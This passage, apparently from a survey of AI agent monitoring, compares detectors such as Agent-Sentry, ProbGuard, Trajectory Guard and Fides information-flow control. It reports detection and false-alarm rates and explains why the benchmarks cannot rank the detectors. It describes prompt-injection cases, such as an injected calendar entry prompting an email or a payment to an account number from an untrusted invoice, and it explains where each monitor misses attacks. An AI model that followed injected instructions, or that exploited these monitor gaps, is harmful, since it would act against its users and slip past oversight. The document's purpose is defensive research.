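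Agent-Sentry also did worse on unfamiliar tasks. Its 5,380 traces include many paraphrases of the same requests, so a test on held-out traces is weak evidence of how it handles new tasks unless all paraphrases of a request are kept in the same split. Sequeira and Iqbal trained it on their own traces and tested it on the original tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. It wrongly stopped 35.6% of benign traces, up from 3.6%, and blocked 90.9% of attacks, down from 96.8%. They attribute this partly to new sequences of tools and partly to requests that rely on an untrusted file for sensitive details, such as account numbers.

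The abstract of their paper reports much better results on these benchmarks, with 94.3% of attacks blocked and 95.1% of benign traces allowed. These results come from a version that uses hand-designed rules instead of the classifier and was fitted and tested on the same traces. On held-out traces, that version blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of benign traces, a false positive rate of 12.9% rather than 4.9%. Sequeira and Iqbal fitted it to all the traces to match rival systems, whose policies cover every tool in advance, but the resulting figures do not predict how it would handle new work.

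### Predicting an unsafe state

The detectors so far flag behaviour that resembles an attack or departs from normal work. The monitor *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) instead estimates the probability that an agent will reach an unsafe state. Experts define the states through yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen, and decide which states are unsafe. ProbGuard then builds a Markov chain by learning the probability of each step between states from recorded runs.

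For example, suppose the stove is on while the robot is in the kitchen. The robot next turns it off with probability 0.8, which ends the danger, or leaves with probability 0.2. Once the robot is away, it returns with probability 0.7, and otherwise the stove causes an accident. If *k* and *a* are the probabilities of an eventual accident when the robot is in the kitchen and away, then

*k* = 0.2 · *a*

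*a* = 0.3 + 0.7 · *k*

Solving these gives *k* ≈ 7% and *a* ≈ 35%. If the operator requires at least an 80% probability of staying safe, ProbGuard intervenes as soon as the robot leaves the kitchen. A detector that flags surprising steps might not react, since leaving the kitchen is common. Conversely, ProbGuard ignores unusual steps that do not make an unsafe state more likely.

In driving simulations, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that produced no false alarms. For household agents, prompting the agent to reconsider after a ProbGuard warning reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, but also reduced completed tasks to 80.4% of their previous level. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but reduced completed tasks further.

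Wang and Wei did not test ProbGuard against prompt injection. An expert would first have to describe the harm, for instance as "private data has left the company", and the chain would need runs that show how an agent gets there. ProbGuard could therefore miss a new kind of harm that an anomaly detector might flag.

### Checking a plan against its task

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) compares a sequence of planned or executed steps with its intended task. Advani trained it on 5,752 good sequences. A recurrent neural network compresses the steps into a short vector. Training moves this vector closer to that of the matching task and away from those of other tasks, while a second network learns to reconstruct the steps from it. A poor match suggests the wrong plan for the task, and a poor reconstruction suggests an odd sequence.

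To test Trajectory Guard, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three unsuitable steps into good sequences, such as closing the music app while looking up new songs. Trajectory Guard detected 91% of the altered sequences with a precision of 94%, which implies it flagged about 5% of good ones. Both kinds of information helped, since training on only the match with the task reduced the F1 score from 0.92 to 0.82, and training on only reconstruction reduced it to 0.75.

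Trajectory Guard's F1 score fell from 0.96 for sequences of two to five steps to 0.87 for those with more than ten, because a fixed-size vector has to represent more steps. It took 32 milliseconds per sequence, while the language models that Advani used for comparison took more than half a second. The best of these models was slightly more accurate overall, with an F1 score of 0.95.

Advani also reports that Trajectory Guard detected 86% of attacked RAS-Eval sessions and 92% of failures from Who&When, a collection of logs from groups of agents. Neither test included normal sessions, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The model had not trained on sequences from either source, so it might have flagged some of them only because they were unfamiliar. Testing it on Zavrak's 605 benign RAS-Eval sessions could help check this.

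### A classifier that recognised no benign traces

A detector trained mostly on attacks can fail badly on normal work. In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2026) trained a language model on 80,851 security examples, an estimated 90% of which concerned attacks. Its accuracy on multiple-choice security questions rose from 42.9% before any of this training to 74.3% after two further rounds.

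Del Rosario then asked it to label 30 traces as benign, suspicious or malicious. It called 10 of the 15 benign traces malicious and the other five suspicious. The 10 malicious labels give the reported false positive rate of 66.7%. It called a smaller share of the attacks malicious, 9 of 15.

One of the false alarms was an ordinary reporting task:

`query_database, generate_pdf, email_report`

The model labeled the sequence as data exfiltration, which it resembles because both involve reading data and sending it out. A general model of attacks has no record of what this agent usually does, whereas a profile of the agent's normal work would accept the sequence if the agent produced such reports every week.

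With only 15 benign traces, the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate runs from about 38% to 88%. Del Rosario blames the false positives on a shortage of benign training data, but confirming this would require retraining the model on balanced data. Telling the model in the prompt that most workflows are harmless, with examples, changed none of the overall results.

### Rules on data instead of a learned profile

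Information-flow control enforces rules about where data may go, so it needs no record of normal behaviour. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) applies it to agents through a system called Fides. Each piece of data has an integrity label, which shows whether it comes from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label, which limits who may receive it. As *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains, the labels form an ordered structure called a lattice, and Fides updates them as data moves through the agent.

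When the agent combines data, the result inherits the restrictions of every part. For instance, a summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted. If Ana and Ben may read one document and Ben and Carla may read the other, only Ben may read a summary of both. A fixed rule can then forbid the agent from sending an email after reading untrusted text, or from sending the summary to Ana.

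In the Lily example, the calendar entry is untrusted. Once the agent reads it, such a rule blocks the email, even if the agent has emailed Lily many times after the same sequence of calls. But one untrusted result can make the whole conversation untrusted, and the rule can then block many legitimate calls.

Fides limits this problem by storing such results in variables. The agent sees a variable's name and can pass its contents to another tool without reading them. If the agent needs to know something about the contents, a language model can inspect them and answer in a restricted form. For example, an answer limited to "overdue" or "not overdue" cannot carry an attacker's instruction, although the attacker might still cause the wrong answer.

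Learned profiles and information-flow control catch different attacks and faults:

| Event | Learned profile | Information-flow control |
|---|---|---|
| Injected email with a normal order and a familiar recipient | Misses it if the profile contains only order and values | Blocks it if the rule forbids emails after untrusted input |
| Agent skips an identity check without any outside influence | Can flag the missing step | Allows it if no data rule applies |
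| Trusted clinic server recommends the wrong department | Can flag the unusual mapping | Allows it because the label says the server is trusted |
| New but permitted workflow | May raise a false alarm | Allows it |
| Payment to an account number from an untrusted invoice | May accept a realistic fake | Can block it, but the same rule blocks genuine invoices |

Information-flow control gives firmer protection where its rules apply, because those rules do not depend on how common an action is. But someone has to label the data sources and decide which flows are acceptable.

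Sequeira and Iqbal did not run Fides, but they tested CaMeL, a related system that derives the permitted flow of control and data from the user's request. CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks on AgentDojo and AgentDyn and completed 31.0% of benign tasks. Agent-Sentry's figure for benign tasks counts only traces in which the agent had already succeeded. CaMeL cannot use recorded traces and had to run the tasks itself, so some of its failures may be unrelated to blocked calls.

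### Why the scores cannot rank the detectors

The published results look easy to compare, but each detector faced a different test.

| Source | Learned from | Attacks or faults in the test | Detected | Benign traces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TraceAegis*, clinic, DeepSeek-V3 | Normal traces | Broken workflows and wrong mappings | 96.3% | About 3% |
| Sequeira and Iqbal, own traces | Normal traces and attacks | Successful prompt injections | 96.8% | 3.6% |
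| Zavrak, RAS-Eval, XGBoost | Normal traces and attacks | Altered arguments and responses | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Advani, altered sequences | Good sequences | Steps inserted by GPT-5 | 91% | About 5% |
| Del Rosario | Mostly attacks | 15 malicious traces | 60% | 66.7% |

A detector trained on attacks has an advantage if the test contains similar ones. Zavrak and Advani both used RAS-Eval, but their results still don't show whose detector is better. Zavrak's classifier learned from other RAS-Eval attacks, while Advani's Trajectory Guard did not. Trajectory Guard had a lower detection rate, but Advani gives no false positive rate on that benchmark, so it could have raised more or fewer false alarms than Zavrak's classifier.

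Precision and F1 scores also depend on how common attacks are in the test. Attacks made up half of the clinic test, 39% of the Agent-Sentry traces and 86% of the RAS-Eval sessions. The clinic detector's precision with DeepSeek-V3 was 97%, but it would be about 0.3% at the rate used earlier, one attack in 10,000 sessions.
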